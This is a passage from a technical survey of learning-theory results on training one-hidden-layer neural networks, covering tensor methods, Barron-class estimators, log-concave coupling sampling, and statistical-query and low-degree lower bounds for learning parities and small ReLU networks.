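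Σ_p σ̂_p² ‖Σ_j a_j w_j^⊗p − Σ_j c_j v_j^⊗p‖² + constant,

where p runs over all degrees, w^⊗p is the product of p copies of w, and σ̂_p is the activation's Hermite coefficient of degree p. Minimising the squared error therefore amounts to decomposing a tensor of every order at once. For a ReLU, σ̂_p is zero at every odd degree above 1. The third-order tensor vanishes, and the first one that can identify the neurons has order four.

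Gradient descent can still fail when this formula holds. In simulations with noiseless labels and new examples at every step, Ge and colleagues found that gradient descent on the squared error stalled before reaching the true network. It succeeded when they kept only the degree-2 and degree-4 Hermite parts of the learner's activation, but they could not prove that it always would.

Ge and colleagues then designed an objective with three parts. The first penalises two learned neurons for overlapping with the same true neuron, the second rewards each learned neuron for aligning with a single true neuron, and the third keeps the weight vectors close to length 1. The first part alone can have bad local minima if some output weights are more than twice as large as others. They proved that with all three parts, every local minimum corresponds to the true hidden weights, up to order and sign, and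 that stochastic gradient descent finds one in polynomial time. This removed the need for a separate decomposition algorithm and for the symmetry condition on the activation. The proof requires positive output weights and at most d neurons, and it does not specify the polynomial in the sample bound.

Bakshi and colleagues allowed output weights of any sign and recovered the network exactly when the labels contain no noise. Their networks have at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, and the k vectors of output weights must be linearly independent. The method first estimates each w_j up to sign by tensor decomposition. Then it uses the zeros that a ReLU produces:

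1. Each neuron gives one number per example, and about half of these numbers are zero. The list of numbers is some linear combination of the network's observed outputs.
2. With high probability, every combination of the outputs that is zero on the same examples is a multiple of that neuron's list.
3. A sufficiently accurate estimate of w_j shows on which examples the neuron is zero. If the sign is wrong, no suitable combination exists.
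4. Gaussian elimination finds the combination exactly, and then the exact weights, up to a positive scale that the output weights absorb.

The running time does not depend on a target error. For noisy labels, a related method recovers the weights approximately in polynomial time. In concurrent work, Rong Ge and other colleagues obtained similar approximate results for inputs with a symmetric distribution. Bakshi and colleagues used those estimates of the weights to extend exact recovery beyond Gaussian inputs.

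With fewer outputs than neurons, their algorithm needs examples on which only one neuron is active. If the k weight vectors are perpendicular, the probability of such an example is k/2^k, or about 1% at k = 10 and 3 in 100 million at k = 30. The running time is therefore exponential in k. The algorithm also requires that no two neurons have output weights in the same direction, which limits a network with a single output to two neurons.

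*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) returned to networks with a single output and added biases. For a ReLU with bias b, the coefficient in the tensor of order p is proportional to the Hermite polynomial of degree p − 2 at b. The third-order coefficient is zero at b = 0, and the fourth-order coefficient is zero at b = ±1. Consecutive Hermite polynomials share no roots, so a neuron that is missing from one tensor is present in the next. The algorithm decomposes several tensors and combines the results.

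Large biases cause a different problem. With a bias of 5, a ReLU is active on all but about 3 in 10 million Gaussian inputs. In a sample of a million examples, it will probably behave as a linear function throughout, and no method can then separate several such neurons. With a bias of −5, the neuron is almost always zero. Awasthi and colleagues recover the neurons with moderate biases and fit a linear function to what remains. Their final network predicts accurately and has at most two more neurons than the target.

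| Work | Activation | Output weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janzamin and colleagues | Symmetric sigmoidal, with biases | Any sign | Known smooth density |
| Ge and colleagues | ReLU and many others, no biases | Positive | Gaussian |
| Bakshi and colleagues | ReLU and similar, no biases | Any sign, at least k outputs | Gaussian or symmetric |
| Awasthi and colleagues | ReLU with biases | Any sign | Gaussian |

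All four methods depend on how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. The method of Awasthi and colleagues works for k up to any fixed power of d, but only after a small random perturbation of the weights, and the order of the tensors grows with that power. Later algorithms for sums of ReLUs do not need the conditions on the weights.

### Tensor decomposition as an obstacle

Mondelli and Montanari asked whether every learner must solve a tensor decomposition problem or whether decomposition is just one possible method. They studied networks of the form y = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_k·x), with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, random unit weight vectors and a cubic activation σ(t) = α₀ + α₁t + α₃t³. The best known polynomial-time algorithms can recover the weight vectors from the tensor T = Σ w_j⊗w_j⊗w_j for k up to about d^1.5. Mondelli and Montanari conjectured that no polynomial-time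 algorithm can approximate even one of them from T beyond this width.

Under this conjecture, they proved that a polynomial-time learner that must output a network of the same form has almost as high a risk as always predicting the average label when k lies between d^1.5 and d², with a small margin at both ends. At d = 100, the range is 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. The result holds for any number of examples, even if the learner can compute exact averages over the input distribution. A network in the class predicts every label perfectly, so a learner with unlimited time can succeed.

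The proof uses the tensor T to generate training data, since T is enough to compute the label of any input without knowing the weights. The cubic part of the label is α₃ Σ (w_j·x)³, which is α₃ times T multiplied by x along all three indices. The linear part requires only the sum of the w_j, which can also be computed from T because every w_j has length 1. A fast learner could therefore train on these labels. Mondelli and Montanari show that in this model a network predicts labels better than their average does only if its weights resemble the true ones, so if the learner succeeded, its output would reveal components of T.

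The same calculation shows why the result does not cover improper learners, which can predict the labels from T without decomposing it. With d = 100, the target is a cubic polynomial with 176,851 coefficients, so least squares finds it from about that many noiseless examples, however many neurons the network has. The conjecture therefore concerns recovering wide networks rather than predicting their labels. For ReLU networks, prediction by polynomial regression needs more data and computing time, because no fixed degree fits a ReLU exactly and the number of coefficients grows roughly as d to the power of the degree.

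## Attempts to reach Barron's rates in polynomial time, 2014 to 2026

Tensor methods recover the neurons of a network that generated the labels. Barron's risk bound holds whenever the norm C_f is finite, so an efficient estimator for his class must predict nearly as well as the best small network even when no small network represents the target function exactly. In one version of the class, the absolute input weights of each neuron sum to at most 1, and exact least squares has a risk of order √(log d / n). McDonald (2025) notes in *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, a thesis that Barron supervised, that no known algorithm computes this least-squares fit in time polynomial in n and d. Several lines of work have tried to avoid computing the exact fit.

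### Infinitely many neurons

The squared error of a network is a convex function of its output weights but not of its input weights. Bach (2017), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, removed the input weights from the problem by including every possible neuron at once:

f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x) dμ(w).

The vector w runs over all unit vectors, and μ gives each neuron its output weight. The learner minimises the training error over every μ whose total absolute weight is at most V. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. For ReLUs, inputs of length at most 1 and a loss with bounded slope, standard theory gives an excess risk of order V/√n, however many neurons the solution uses.

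The usual algorithm for such a problem is the conditional gradient method, which works like the version of Barron's greedy method that fits the residuals r_i. Each round adds the neuron with the largest |Σ r_i σ(w·x_i)|, and after t rounds the training error is within order V²/t of the minimum. Finding that neuron is again the difficult step. If the neurons are thresholds with outputs 1 and −1, and every residual is also 1 or −1, the sum is the number of examples that a halfspace labels correctly minus the number it gets wrong. Maximizing it means finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard. Bach showed that certain approximate solutions of this step would preserve the risk bound, but he found no polynomial-time method for computing them and left open whether one exists.

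### Fixed features and kernels

A random-feature method avoids the search by drawing k neurons at random and fitting only their output weights, which takes about nk² operations. A kernel method predicts with α₁K(x₁, x) + … + α_nK(x_n, x), where K is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Finding the coefficients takes about n³ operations. As McDonald explains, gradient descent on a very wide network with small initial weights can also amount to regression on a fixed set of functions.

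Barron's lower bound for fixed functions applies to all these methods, and its proof counts waves. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1]^100. For every choice of four coordinates, take the wave

cos(2π(x_a + x_b + x_c + x_e)).

There are 3,921,225 such waves. Any two of them are uncorrelated, and each has a Barron norm of 4π, or about 12.6. If the learner's features span a space of dimension k, the fractions of variance they capture, summed over all the waves, total at most k. A million features therefore capture at most 26% of a wave's variance on average, whatever the features are. Yet each wave varies along a single direction, and 32 ReLUs fitted to that direction capture more than 99% of the wave's variance.

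The same count applies to kernel methods with k = n, even if the kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, because the n functions K(x_i, x) depend on the training inputs and not on the labels. A kernel method with a million examples therefore misses at least 74% of the variance on average. Exhaustive search needs far less data, because the finite-class bound grows with the logarithm of the number of waves, and that logarithm is only about 15. The contrast is greater at higher frequencies. There are 1.7 × 10^13 waves that use ten coordinates, and they have a norm of only about 20.

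### Networks with bounded weights

A kernel method can still succeed on a class that excludes such waves. *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015) limits the size of the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's input weight vector has length at most L, and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most L. The inputs have length at most 1 and may follow any distribution. The number of neurons is unlimited.

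The kernel is

K(x, z) = 1/(2 − x·z) = Σ_j (x·z)^j / 2^(j+1),

so the method performs regression on monomials of every degree, with a heavier penalty on higher degrees. If the activation has the power series σ(t) = Σ β_j t^j, every network in the class has a kernel norm of at most B, where

B² = L² Σ_j 2^(j+1) β_j² L^(2j).

About B² log(1/δ)/ε² examples are then enough to predict within ε of the best network. Training is a convex problem with n unknowns. The learner is improper, and it needs no assumption that a network generated the labels.

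The number of examples required depends heavily on the activation. For σ(t) = t², B² is 8L⁶. With constants set to one and δ ignored, L = 3 and ε = 0.1 then require about 580,000 examples. For a smoothed step function, the bound on B² grows like e^(4πL²), up to powers of L, and the same calculation gives about 10^56 examples. The running time is therefore polynomial in d and 1/ε only when L is fixed. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the method nevertheless performed about as well as standard network training.

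Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if intersections of halfspaces are intractable to learn, no activation resembling a step or a ReLU allows a running time polynomial in L. This leaves open a wide range of running times that grow faster than any polynomial in L but more slowly than e^(4πL²).

For sigmoid networks, they give a second bound that is closer to Barron's setting. The coordinates of the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most L. With one hidden layer, the data and time needed are d raised to a polynomial in L log(1/ε). For fixed L, this is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential.

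### Gradient descent with noise

Mean-field Langevin training keeps the neurons adjustable and adds Gaussian noise to each step of gradient descent, with a strength set by a temperature τ. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, it minimises the regularised training error minus τ times the entropy of the neurons' distribution, which is a convex function of that distribution. In 2022 Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki, and separately Lénaïc Chizat, proved that under suitable conditions this objective approaches its minimum at a rate e^(−ct), where t is the training time and c is a positive constant.

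The constant c can be extremely small. With the rest of the network held fixed, a neuron moves like a noisy particle through an energy landscape, and at temperature τ it takes time of order e^(h/τ) to cross a barrier of height h. If the training error makes this energy vary by at most M, the standard perturbation argument guarantees only that c is at least of order e^(−M/τ). Raising the temperature speeds up convergence but spreads the neurons out in d dimensions. The entropy term then adds an error of order dτ, up to logarithms, so a target error of ε can require τ to be about ε/d. For M = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this makes the factor e^(M/τ) equal to e^1000, or about 10^434.

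*Mean-Field Analysis of Polynomial-Width Two-Layer Neural Network Beyond Finite Time Horizon* (Glasgow et al., 2025) studies easier targets, which depend on only one direction of the input. When the learner's neurons have the right nonlinearity, a network with polynomially many neurons closely follows the infinitely wide network throughout training, which takes time polynomial in d. Barron's class is far larger than this family of targets.

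### Log-concave coupling

A Bayesian method averages the predictions of many networks, giving more weight to those that fit well, instead of looking for the best one. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, proposed a way to draw these networks quickly when the learner adds one neuron at a time. McDonald and Barron (2025), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, extended it to all k neurons together.

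In the joint version, the output weights are fixed at V/k or −V/k, and the absolute input weights of each neuron sum to at most 1. The activation ψ is smooth, with ψ(0) = 0. The learner draws the input weights w from the posterior density

p(w) ∝ p₀(w) exp(−(β/2) Σ (y_i − f_w(x_i))²),

where p₀ is a prior density. The number β sets the influence of the data. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the networks with the smallest training error.

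Random-walk algorithms can sample in polynomial time from a *log-concave* density, which is one whose logarithm is concave. Such a density has no separate peaks, but the posterior of a network usually has many, because exchanging two neurons with the same output weight turns one peak into another of equal height.

McDonald and Barron introduce an auxiliary variable for every example i and neuron j:

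ξ_ij = w_j·x_i + Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ.

The algorithm first draws all the ξ_ij from their marginal distribution and then draws w given ξ. The resulting w has exactly the posterior distribution, and both draws are fast if both densities are log-concave.

This can work, for example, for a single weight w whose density is an equal mixture of two bell curves of variance 1, centred at −1.3 and 1.3. That density has two peaks, but adding noise of variance 1 to w gives a variable ξ whose density has only one. Knowing ξ makes weights near one value more likely, so the density of w given ξ also has one peak. Both densities are log-concave. With centres at −2 and 2, no noise level works, because the noise variance would have to be at least 3 to make the density of ξ log-concave and at most 1/3 to do the same for w given ξ.

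For the network, the argument compares curvatures:

1. The log posterior can curve upwards because ψ is nonlinear. In any direction, this upward curvature is at most βa₂CV/k times the sum of the squared changes in w_j·x_i, where a₂ bounds |ψ″| and C bounds the residuals.
2. Conditioning on ξ subtracts ρ times the same sum. The density of w given ξ is therefore log-concave if ρ is at least βa₂CV/k. McDonald and Barron use twice this value, to allow for a correction that arises because they exclude extreme values of ξ.
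3. The density of ξ is log-concave if, given ξ, the numbers w_j·x_i have a variance of at most 1/ρ in every direction. A uniform prior helps here, because each weight has a prior variance of only about 1/d².

The sampler for ξ needs the average of w given ξ at every step. A second, inner sampler can estimate this average because the density of w given ξ is also log-concave.

### What the sampling theorem requires

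McDonald and Barron proved that both densities are log-concave if

k log(2kd/δ) ≤ βn and kd ≥ A₃(βn)².

The number δ limits the probability of the excluded values of ξ and is at most 0.054. A₃ depends on V, the activation and the size of the residuals. The first condition limits k to βn/log(2kd/δ). Putting this into the second gives

d ≥ A₃ βn log(2kd/δ).

A wider network therefore cannot make up for a low input dimension, which must exceed βn by a factor of A₃ and a logarithm.

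The risk bounds use a different prior, which restricts the weights to a grid. For the joint version, setting k = 1/β = (n/log d)^(1/4) gives an excess risk of order (log d/n)^(1/4).

| Version | Fast sampling, continuous uniform prior | Excess risk, grid prior | Examples for 0.1 at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons together | Both conditions above | (log d/n)^(1/4) | 46,000 |
| One neuron at a time | d > 20(βRn)² | (log d/n)^(1/3) | 4,600 |
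| Exact least squares | No polynomial-time method | (log d/n)^(1/2) | 460 |

The last column sets constants to 1. In the second row, R is the largest residual, and |ψ″| is at most 1. The cube-root bound comes from McDonald's thesis. The 2024 paper also covers a Gaussian prior with a small variance. The one-neuron sampler works in every dimension for this prior, but the paper gives no risk bound for it.

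With a million examples, the choices behind the joint risk bound give about 14 neurons and β near 0.07. If V and the bounds on ψ and its derivatives are 1 and the residuals are at most 2, A₃ is about 780. The sampling theorem then requires inputs with about 3 × 10^11 coordinates. McDonald and Barron point out that the learner can reach any dimension by repeating coordinates, since splitting a weight among copies changes neither the function nor the sum of the absolute weights. An input with 100 coordinates would need about three billion copies of each.

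### Why the two guarantees do not combine

A polynomial-time estimator needs both the sampling guarantee and the risk guarantee to hold for the same prior. McDonald tried to extend the risk bound from the grid prior to the continuous prior, but the extra error in the proof did not shrink as n grew. The thesis leaves the problem open. The abstract of the journal version, *Rapid Bayesian computation and estimation for neural networks via log-concave coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2026), describes the sampling result but does not mention a risk bound.

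Under the present sampling conditions, a short calculation shows that the continuous uniform prior cannot give a useful estimator:

1. Relative entropy measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. Here it is at most βnC²/2, because the exponent in the posterior lies between −βnC²/2 and 0.
2. For a fixed input x, the prior makes w_j·x about 1/√d in size. Raising its typical size to a larger value t in all k neurons takes a relative entropy of order kdt².
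3. Hence t² is at most of order C²βn/(kd). The condition kd ≥ A₃(βn)² reduces this to C²/(A₃βn), which tends to zero as βn grows.
4. Since ψ(0) = 0, the average prediction also tends to zero at every input, whatever the labels are.

In the case with a million examples, the average prediction stays below 0.001 in absolute value, even if every label is 1. The density is easy to sample because the data have hardly changed it. Repeating the inputs does not help, because the argument also holds for the enlarged input.

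McDonald and Barron conjecture that conditioning on ξ never raises the variance much above its value under the prior. If they are right, sampling would need kd to exceed only a constant times βn. The calculation would then allow t of order one, which would remove this obstacle, but there would still be no risk bound.

### Comparison with known hard functions

A polynomial-time estimator whose risk bound grows only polynomially with C_f would conflict with cryptographic assumptions, because a cosine of one weighted sum can be hard to learn even when its Barron norm is only about √d. Hardness results for intersections of halfspaces provide another test of such estimators. None of the methods above contradicts these results, though the reasons differ.

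Bach's formulation still includes the hard functions. With a loss that penalises wrong signs and small margins, its networks can represent intersections of halfspaces with V polynomial in d. If these intersections cannot be learned in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out the neuron search well enough on every data set. Kernel methods with fixed features run fast on the same data but are not guaranteed to reach a small error.

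Zhang and colleagues' bound L excludes the hard functions. Scaling an input of d bits to length 1 multiplies the input weights by √d. At d = 100, even a neuron that depends on one bit with weight 1 then has L = 10, and e^(4πL²) is about 10^546. For Langevin training, fitting the hard functions accurately may require a temperature τ so low that the time bound becomes exponential. Glasgow et al. keep the target's nonlinearity fixed as d grows, while the hard cosines oscillate faster.

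McDonald argues that if the sampling and risk results could be combined and extended to neurons whose absolute weights sum to d, this would not contradict the hardness of learning intersections of halfspaces. A smooth network cannot match the 0–1 labels of these intersections exactly, so its squared error has a minimum ε* above zero. Rounding its predictions gives a classification error of up to 8ε*, whereas the hardness result, as McDonald states it, concerns arbitrarily small errors.

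Klivans and Sherstov's theorem also rules out predictors only slightly better than guessing. If an intersection of m halfspaces has balanced labels, at least one of the halfspaces has a correlation of order 1/m with them, so a network can beat the best constant prediction by order 1/m² in squared error. A polynomial-time learner that came close enough to the best network would gain part of this advantage and break the cipher. So if the lattice assumption holds, a joined theorem cannot extend to all weights of polynomial size. This conflict does not arise when the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 and the activation is fixed. Zhang and colleagues already have a quasi-polynomial algorithm for sigmoid networks of that kind.

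## Lower bounds for gradient-like learners, 2020 to 2025

Several of the methods aimed at Barron's class depend on gradients or other averages over the data. Theorists can prove, without a cryptographic assumption, that learners restricted to such averages cannot efficiently learn some small networks, even on Gaussian inputs.

### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s to study learning from mislabelled data. The learner submits a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number within τ of the true average E[q(x, y)]. It never sees individual examples. An average over n real examples is usually within about 1/√n of the truth, so answering a query with tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A correlational SQ (CSQ) learner may ask only for averages of the form E[y g(x)], where g does not depend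 on the label.

Gradient descent on squared error is close to a CSQ learner, as Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) show in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*. If the learner's network computes h_θ(x), the gradient of its risk with respect to the weights θ is

2E[h_θ(x)∇h_θ(x)] − 2E[y∇h_θ(x)].

The first term does not involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without any examples. Each coordinate of the second term is one correlational query. Training a network with P parameters for T steps therefore takes PT queries, whatever its architecture, starting weights or step size. Some other losses depend nonlinearly on the label and require general statistical queries.

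### Why uncorrelated functions are hard to find

Suppose a class contains N functions f₁, …, f_N, each with an average square of 1, and that E[f_i f_j] = 0 for every pair. The standard lower bound takes four steps:

1. The learner asks for the correlation of the labels with a function g whose average square is at most 1. The numbers E[g f_i]² add up to at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of a vector along perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length.
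2. At most 1/τ² of the functions can therefore have a correlation with g larger than τ in size. For all the others, 0 is a valid answer.
3. If every answer is 0, then Q queries exclude at most Q/τ² functions.
4. By the same inequality, the learner's final predictor can be close to only a few of the functions that remain. To succeed on all of them, the learner needs at least order Nτ² queries.

The argument also works for functions with small pairwise correlations. If no pair has a correlation above γ, each query excludes at most 2/(τ² − γ) functions, so the bound is useful as long as τ is well above √γ.

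Parity functions are the standard example. If each of the d bits is written as 1 or −1, the parity of a subset S is the product of the bits in S. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets, which averages to zero over uniformly random inputs, so all 2^d parities are uncorrelated. With d = 100 and tolerance τ = 10^−6, each query takes about 10^12 examples, and a correlational learner still needs about 10^18 queries. In general, it needs either order 2^(d/3) queries or a tolerance below 2^(−d/3).

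General statistical queries are no better than correlational ones for learning parity. When y is always 1 or −1, every query can be written as q(x, y) = a(x) + y b(x). The average of a(x) is the same for every target, so only the average of y b(x), which is a correlational query, can provide information about the target.

Gaussian elimination needs about d examples. For d = 100, the linear equations from 110 random examples have a single solution with probability above 99.9%, and solving them takes about a million operations. The method adds individual equations together so that unwanted bits cancel exactly, which a learner that sees only averages cannot do.

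Label noise removes Gaussian elimination's advantage. If each label is flipped with probability p, all correlations shrink by the factor 1 − 2p, so exhaustive search needs only about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples. But one wrong label can make elimination fail. With d = 100 and a quarter of the labels flipped, a batch of 100 examples contains no error with probability about 3 in 10^13. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that specialists expect learning noisy parities on s of the d bits to take d^(Ω(s)) steps even at very low noise, and that several ciphers rely on this assumption.

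Even with noise, some algorithms can slightly beat the SQ bound. Around 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that learns noisy parities on d bits in 2^(O(d/log d)) steps. For parities on about log d · log log d bits, it runs in time polynomial in d, while SQ learners need more than polynomially many queries.

### Hiding a network in a plane

Parity is defined on bits, and nobody knew how to embed it in a small network on Gaussian inputs. In 2020 two groups independently found other families of nearly uncorrelated networks with one hidden layer.

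Goel and colleagues choose a set S of log₂ k input coordinates, where k is a power of two. The network has k neurons, one for each way of assigning a sign to every coordinate in S. A neuron's input weights are its signs, scaled to length 1, and its output weight is the product of the signs. Reversing the sign of one coordinate in S reverses the sign of the network's output, while reversing any other coordinate changes nothing. If two sets S and S′ of the same size differ, some coordinate belongs only to S. Reversing that coordinate flips the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs, so the product averages to zero.

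For d = 100 and k = 16, this gives 3,921,225 uncorrelated networks. In general there are about d^(log k) of them, and Goel and colleagues prove that a CSQ learner needs d^(Ω(log k)) queries even with a tolerance as fine as d^(−Ω(log k)).

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, raised the exponent from log k to k. Their network depends on only two directions of the input. Let u and v be the coordinates of x in a plane, and let k be a multiple of 4. The network is

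f(u, v) = Σ_j (−1)^j max(0, u cos(2πj/k) + v sin(2πj/k)), for j = 1, …, k.

The k weight vectors point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, with alternating output signs. For k = 4 the sum is |u| − |v|. For k = 8 it is

|u| + |v| − |u + v|/√2 − |u − v|/√2.

In the second case the four terms have the same average, so f has mean zero. Its correlations with u², uv and v² are also zero.

A rotation argument shows that this cancellation continues as k grows. Turning the plane by 2π/k moves each neuron onto its neighbour, which has the opposite sign, so f becomes −f. A polynomial of degree p in u and v, viewed as a function of the angle, is a sum of waves that repeat at most p times around the circle. The same turn multiplies a wave that repeats q times by e^(2πiq/k). Such a wave can correlate with f only if this factor is −1, which first happens at q = k/2. Hence f is uncorrelated with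 every polynomial of degree below k/2, so its Hermite expansion starts at degree k/2.

The learner must find the plane, which may lie anywhere in the d-dimensional input space. If c is the largest cosine of an angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in another, the degree-p parts of the two corresponding networks contribute at most c^p times their size to the correlation. The networks have no parts below degree k/2, so the correlation is at most c^(k/2) when f is scaled to have an average square of 1. For random planes c is roughly 1/√d, and there is a set of planes, exponentially large in a power of d, in which every pair has a c almost this small.

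By the standard argument, a CSQ learner must then either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or use a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)), which requires d^(Ω(k)) examples. In a million dimensions, for instance, one can choose more than 10^250 planes with all cosines below 0.05. With k = 16, the correlations are at most 4 × 10^−11, so distinguishing the networks requires a tolerance of about 6 × 10^−6, or about 26 billion examples per query, although the network has only about 16 million input weights.

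The tensor methods of the previous decade required linearly independent weight vectors. In the lower-bound construction, all k weight vectors lie in one plane, and the low-order tensors that those methods decompose are zero. The construction requires negative output weights because the neurons' contributions at degree 2 cannot cancel if all output weights are positive. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this fact to learn networks with positive output weights in polynomial time for k up to about √(log d).

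Both bounds apply to correlational queries with noiseless real-valued labels. Goel and colleagues also consider labels of 1 or −1 whose average at each x is the network's output passed through a function such as tanh. For these labels, general queries again reduce to correlational ones, so the bound covers every SQ learner.

### Training networks on sparse parities

If the hidden subset contains only s of the d bits, there are about d^s parities to distinguish, so for small s the lower bound does not rule out successful training. Barak and colleagues tested this in 2022 with d = 10, 20 and 30 and s = 2, 3 and 4. They tried 15 configurations, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. In every case, for at least one of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. The number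 of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to s, but the exponent was larger at larger d.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily while the error is still flat. Two other findings also contradict the idea that the abrupt fall comes from a lucky random guess. None of a million repeated runs finished unusually early, and networks with up to three million neurons did not speed up in proportion to their size, as parallel guessing would.

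The first gradient shows where this growth comes from. For a single ReLU with all input weights equal to 1, trained to correlate with the labels, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of y x_i over inputs whose coordinates have a positive sum. The product y x_i is a parity of s − 1 bits if i belongs to S and of s + 1 bits otherwise. The majority of the bits correlates more strongly with the shorter parity. With d = 99 and s = 2, the gradient is about 0.04 for the two relevant weights and about 0.0004 in size for each of the others. In general the difference is of order d^(−(s−1)/2), so on the order of d^(s−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to identify S.

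The networks also tolerated noise. One with 100 ReLUs learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 even with 49% of the training labels flipped, so it cannot have been doing a hidden form of Gaussian elimination.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turned the lower bound into a trade-off between four resources. Let a network have P parameters and train for T steps with gradients accurate to τ. If the errors in the gradients may be as harmful as possible, training has a success probability of at most δ on some parity whenever

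PT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ (number of subsets of size s).

For d = 100, s = 20, a million parameters and 10,000 steps, a success probability above one half requires 1/τ² to exceed about 13 billion. The quantity 1/τ² is the number of examples per gradient, up to logarithmic factors.

Edelman and colleagues showed that a wider network can make up for fewer examples if each neuron starts with only a few nonzero input weights. By chance, some neurons then start with nonzero weights on relevant bits and need less data to find the rest. The same approach helped on a benchmark of 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, where wide, sparsely initialized networks sometimes beat tuned random forests.

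*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) presents a later method that updates each weight using only the sign of its gradient. With 2^(Θ(s)) neurons and batches of about d^(s−1) examples, the method learns the parity in O(s log d) steps. Each example supplies about d numbers per neuron, so for fixed s this amounts to about d^s queries, which matches the SQ lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

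The SQ bound shows that for each algorithm some parity is hard, and it allows worst-case errors in the answers. It therefore does not explain why training also fails on one particular large parity, such as the parity of all d bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved this failure for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent with Gaussian noise. The training objective is the correlation between the network's output and the label. A network with s + 1 neurons can compute a parity of s bits exactly, but after any number of steps that is not exponential in s, the correlation is below e^(−s/18) with high probability.

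The proof is again based on the gradient. For a random Gaussian weight vector w, the squared correlation between a parity of s bits and the indicator of w·x > 0 averages less than 6e^(−s/4). The gradient is therefore so small almost everywhere that the weights follow a random walk. The correlation can be much larger when the weights are all equal, so the choice of starting weights matters.

The constants in this theorem are large. With d = 2,000, 100 neurons, 10,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the theorem applies only when s is at least about 1,000. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities.

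### Low-degree polynomial tests

Statisticians often use a related kind of evidence for problems where the task is to detect a hidden structure. The data come either from a "null" distribution, such as random labels, or from a "planted" one, in which the labels follow a hidden rule. A low-degree test computes a polynomial of degree at most D in all the data and checks whether its value is unusually large. The best such test maximises

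E_planted[f] / √(E_null[f²])

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. If the maximum stays close to 1, which a constant f already achieves, then no polynomial of that degree separates the two cases reliably.

A polynomial of degree D in N data entries has about N^D terms, so logarithmic degree corresponds roughly to polynomial running time. Many fast methods, including those based on eigenvalues, are approximately polynomials of this degree. In *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression*, Xie and Huang (2026) prove that polynomials of logarithmic degree cannot beat the accuracy of their own fast test, up to logarithmic factors. They take this as evidence that no fast test can, but note that such classes of algorithms "do not capture all polynomial-time algorithms".

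When a parity's hidden subset has s bits, every polynomial of degree at most s has exactly the same average under parity labels as under random labels. For s = d/2, low-degree tests therefore fail, as SQ learners do, even though Gaussian elimination succeeds.

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that such exceptions disappear if the problem is symmetric under relabelling and includes some random noise. The general form of the conjecture is that if polynomials of degree D fail, every algorithm needs about N^D time. In 2020 Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein found a flaw in the original noise condition, but it was easy to repair.

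In 2025, Rares-Darius Buhai, Jun-Ting Hsieh, Aayush Jain and Pravesh Kothari refuted the general conjecture. Their data consist of one bit for every pair of N points, as in a random network. Polynomials of degree almost N cannot distinguish their planted distribution from coin flips, so the conjecture implies that the problem takes nearly exponential time. But an algorithm that decodes noisy values of a hidden polynomial solves it in time N^(O(log N)), even when a small share of the bits is changed at random. This is more than polynomial time, so the counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists when polynomials of slightly more than logarithmic degree fail.

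### Algorithms beyond the bounds

A CSQ lower bound may not hold for all SQ learners. Suppose the inputs x_i are independent standard Gaussians and the label y is the product of the inputs in a hidden set S. The products for different sets are uncorrelated, like parities, so a CSQ learner needs about d^(|S|) queries. But the average of y²x_i² is 3 if i belongs to S and 1 if it does not, so an SQ learner can find S with d queries, suitably clipped, at a tolerance that does not depend on d. This does not work for parity, because y² is always 1. Some later algorithms for sums of ReLUs also avoid the CSQ bounds by using the labels nonlinearly.

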